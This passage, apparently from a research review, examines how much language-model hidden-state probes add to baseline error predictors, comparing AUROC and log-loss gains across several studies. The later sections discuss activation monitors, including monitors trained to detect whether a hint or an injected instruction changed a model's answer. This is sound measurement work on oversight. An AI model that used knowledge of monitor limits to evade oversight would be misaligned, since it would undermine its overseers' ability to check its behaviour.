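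Another of their tests supports this reading. They divided the identifiers into five sets and tested on one set at a time, using only that set's labels and hidden states. Qwen's baseline fell to 0.809, and the gain rose to 0.0285, equivalent to an independent clue of 0.67. This version changes the prediction task as well as the split, so the comparison is rough.

### What changes the gain

The gain from adding hidden states depends most on which blocks the baseline includes. When Li and colleagues removed the generation and sampling signals, Qwen's multiple-choice baseline fell from 0.820 to 0.568 and the gain rose from 0.029 to 0.257. Llama's gain rose to 0.222. Yet the accuracy of the combined predictors fell, to 0.825 for Qwen and 0.782 for Llama. A text-only baseline would have made the hidden states' contribution look large, even though token probabilities and sampling can supply most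 of it too.

Llama's result also depended on what the text block contained. Llama usually explained its choice, with a median response of 886 characters, but the original block contained only the text of the chosen option. Adding the full response cut the gain from 0.060 to 0.039. Qwen usually wrote just a letter, and its gain hardly changed. Li and colleagues represented text by word and character counts, so a fine-tuned text model might have reduced the gains further.

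A combined baseline can also be worse than one of its parts. On multiple choice, Qwen's block of generation and sampling signals scored 0.826 alone, compared with 0.820 for all five blocks together, perhaps because the other four were weak and added noise. The gain from adding hidden states would be 0.023 if measured from 0.826, instead of 0.029. Li and colleagues checked for this problem by requiring the combined baseline to score no more than 0.02 below any single block, allowing for sampling error. They also required the final predictor to beat every block, which it did in all the main tests.

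The gain also depends on the type of probe. On the same Qwen multiple-choice states, a small neural network gave a gain of only 0.0045, compared with 0.0289 for logistic regression and 0.0228 for XGBoost. Many of the neural network's training runs had not converged, so its low gain is weak evidence about how much the hidden states can add.

A better probe doesn't necessarily add much more. Li and colleagues rewrote each identifier as a sentence claiming that it was in the catalog, then trained a probe on the hidden state at the end of that sentence. This raised the probe's own AUROC from 0.944 to 0.978, but the gain from adding the probe to the combined baselines rose only from 0.0016 to 0.0043. The estimated gain can be negative, since a combined predictor can overfit. Adding one probe for identifiers lowered the AUROC by 0.0013, though that difference may be noise.

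Stacking may miss some of what hidden states could add. It trains the probe to predict errors without the baseline scores, so the probe may rely mostly on information already in those scores. A single classifier trained on both the scores and the hidden states could learn to use information that the scores lack, but it would need more data to avoid overfitting.

The number of errors limits precision more than the number of questions does. One of Kirin's tests used hidden states from just before the final answer line. The estimated gain was 0.141, but the test set had only about 19 wrong answers and the interval ran from 0.004 to 0.290. With four times as many questions, the estimated gain was 0.111 and the interval ran from 0.056 to 0.169.

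### AUROC and log loss

Log loss, the average negative log-probability of the true outcome, is an alternative to AUROC. In the earlier example, the weak clue that raised AUROC from 0.80 to 0.85 lowered log loss from 0.722 to 0.675 bits. This reduction of 0.047 bits estimates how much usable information the hidden states add to the baseline, the quantity Hewitt and colleagues set out to measure.

Log loss and AUROC can give different results. Rescaling an overconfident baseline's probabilities can lower log loss while leaving AUROC unchanged. This improvement doesn't require hidden states, so a fair test calibrates the baseline before measuring what they add. The baseline's log loss also limits the possible improvement, since a log loss of 0.05 bits cannot fall by more than 0.05 bits.

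Whether hidden states add anything is also a separate question from how much they add. Enserro and Miller report that, for normally distributed data and a correct model, a new marker significantly improves a regression if and only if it significantly improves AUROC, though the AUROC gain may be small.

### Related measures of access to the model

Parrack and colleagues proposed a similar measure in 2025, the black-to-white boost. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes it as how much a monitor improves when it is given probe scores. Like the conditional gain, the boost measures only what a probe adds to a predictor that already has other evidence. But if the monitor is a language model that has not learned how reliable the probe is, the boost may be small because the model uses the scores badly.

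Probes may add little to a strong monitor. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) combined probes with language models that judged how much was at stake in a conversation. The combination beat either method alone except when the judge was Llama-3.3-70B, which used the most compute of the judges tested. However, the task was to assess a property of the conversation rather than to predict what the model would do.

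Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, compared monitors that had the same design but used different computations from the same model. They gave four models of 12 to 32 billion parameters a hint or an injected instruction, then trained added weights in each model to predict whether the hint or instruction had changed its answer. One monitor used the computations from the original run. Another used the model's computations on the same text repackaged as a single user message, so it was in effect a text-only classifier as large as the target model.

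Monitors with access to the original run beat the strongest alternative in every setting, but by at most 0.014 AUROC. In tests on all four models, their AUROCs were 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.95 to 0.97 for the repackaged text and 0.87 to 0.91 for a paraphrase. These margins compare separately trained monitors, so they don't measure how much access to the original run adds when combined with the alternatives. The monitors could also usually see the model's answer. Oldfield and colleagues also found an advantage when the monitor had to predict how the model would respond to a hint it had not yet seen, which is closer to forecasting from the prompt.

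### Gains at the end of the prompt

The gains that Li and colleagues found may not carry over to the prompt-final state. In *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (2026), removing the question's hidden states from a correctness predictor that kept the answer's states changed its AUROC by less than 0.01 on questions without supporting documents. Removing the answer's states lowered AUROC by 0.032 on TriviaQA. The answer's states can also include information from the question.

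However, the baseline is also weaker before the answer exists, because it lacks the answer's wording and later token probabilities. The conditional gain could therefore be smaller or larger at the end of the prompt than at the answer.

Kirin measured how much hidden states add to combined baselines for a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times on every token. On 1,164 logic questions, adding the state at the last prompt token to six features of the question raised AUROC by 0.026, with an interval from −0.010 to 0.058. On 2,000 GSM8K problems, adding the state to prompt length and the number of solution steps raised AUROC by 0.012, with an interval from −0.093 to 0.122. Both intervals include zero, so the state may add nothing to these baselines.

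On another 600 GSM8K problems, adding the same kind of state raised AUROC by 0.167, with an interval from 0.042 to 0.285. But the baseline's AUROC was 0.445, which is 0.055 below chance, so this result is weak evidence that the hidden state adds anything to a competent baseline.

Hidden states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning may add more. On the logic questions, they predicted correctness about as well as token probabilities combined with question features. Combining all three raised AUROC by 0.053, to 0.734. The interval for this gain just included zero, and it also included zero in 15 of 31 equally valid ways of dividing the data. The gain was similar, 0.049, when the baseline also included the prompt-final state, which suggests that some of the useful information appeared only after reasoning began.

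The early-reasoning probe no longer added anything measurable once the baseline included agreement among four completed answers to each question. Kirin did not run this test on the prompt-final state. The logic test also had only 59 wrong answers out of 735. If the prompt-final gain of 0.026 is real, showing that it is above zero would take roughly 1.7 times as many test questions.
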